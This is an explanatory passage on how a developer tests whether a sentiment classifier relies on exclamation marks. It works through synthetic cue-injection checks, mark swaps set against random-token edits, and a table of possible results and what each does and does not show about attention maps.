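The developer first checks that her test can detect a cue. She labels reviews by coin toss, ends every positive one with an exclamation mark and every negative one with a full stop, and trains a network of the same design on them. The texts contain no other exclamation marks. The network gets 97% of new reviews right, so at least about 94% of its predictions must depend on the mark. When she swaps the marks in 1,000 reviews, 962 predictions change, so the test works. If only 300 had changed, she would have to look for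 a mistake in her editing program before continuing.

That network had nothing to rely on except the mark, which makes the cue easy to detect. To check the test on a weaker dependence, she can use a more general form of Zhou and colleagues' method, which keeps each original label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. She then adds the mark that matches the new label. If $r$ is at least 0.5, predictions that ignore the mark can be right at most a share $r$ of the time. A network with accuracy $p$ must therefore depend on the mark in at least this share of reviews:

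$$q \ge \frac{p - r}{1 - r}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 90%, that is at least half. Swapping the marks changes 540 of 1,000 predictions, which is consistent with the limit. When she trains another network on reviews with randomly chosen final marks, the swap changes only 4 predictions, so the test doesn't detect a cue where there is none to learn.

She then tests the company's classifier on 1,000 ordinary reviews. Of these, 400 contain exclamation marks, which she replaces with full stops. The other 600 end in a full stop, which she replaces with an exclamation mark. She swaps the marks instead of deleting them so that the edited reviews still resemble the training data.

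For comparison, she replaces the same number of random tokens in each review with random tokens from other reviews. She does this 20 times and takes the average number of changed predictions. These are four possible results:

| Predictions changed by exclamation mark edits | Predictions changed by random edits | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | The classifier depends on exclamation marks in about 12% of reviews like these (give or take 2 points), far more than on an average token. A repair is justified. |
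| 120 | 115 | Almost any small edit changes the label about as often. The classifier is fragile, and exclamation marks are not a special problem. |
| 22 | 20 | Exclamation marks decide few labels, about as many as random tokens do. The heavy attention needs another explanation. |
| 0 | 20 | The classifier's dependence on exclamation marks is probably below 0.3% for reviews and edits like these. |

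The comparison is demanding because some random edits will replace words like "dreadful", which ought to change the label. She should therefore look at the direction of the changes too. If nearly all the removals that change a label turn it from positive to negative, and nearly all the additions that change one do the reverse, the classifier treats the marks as signs of a positive review. This would be worth knowing even if only 22 labels changed. She should also record the probabilities, since a review that drops from 0.99 to 0.70 keeps its positive label.

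If the counts are 22 and 20, the attention may still be sensibly placed, because the full stop can hold the same summary of the sentence as the exclamation mark it replaced. To test for such a summary, she would have to replace the hidden state without changing the text.

A result of 120 against 20 would confirm her suspicion, but it would not make the map a good explanation of the labels on individual reviews. Suppose removing the exclamation marks changed the label in 50 of the 400 reviews that had them, and the average weight on the marks was 0.21 in those 50 and 0.20 in the other 350. She would have found a real fault with the map's help, but she could barely use the weights to tell which reviews the fault affected.

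A result of zero would come closest to showing that the classifier doesn't depend on exclamation marks. Even then, if the true rate were 0.3%, about one in twenty samples of 1,000 reviews would show no changes, while 3,000 labels in a million reviews would depend on an exclamation mark. The result also wouldn't cover capital letters or emoji, which the classifier may also have learned to treat as praise.
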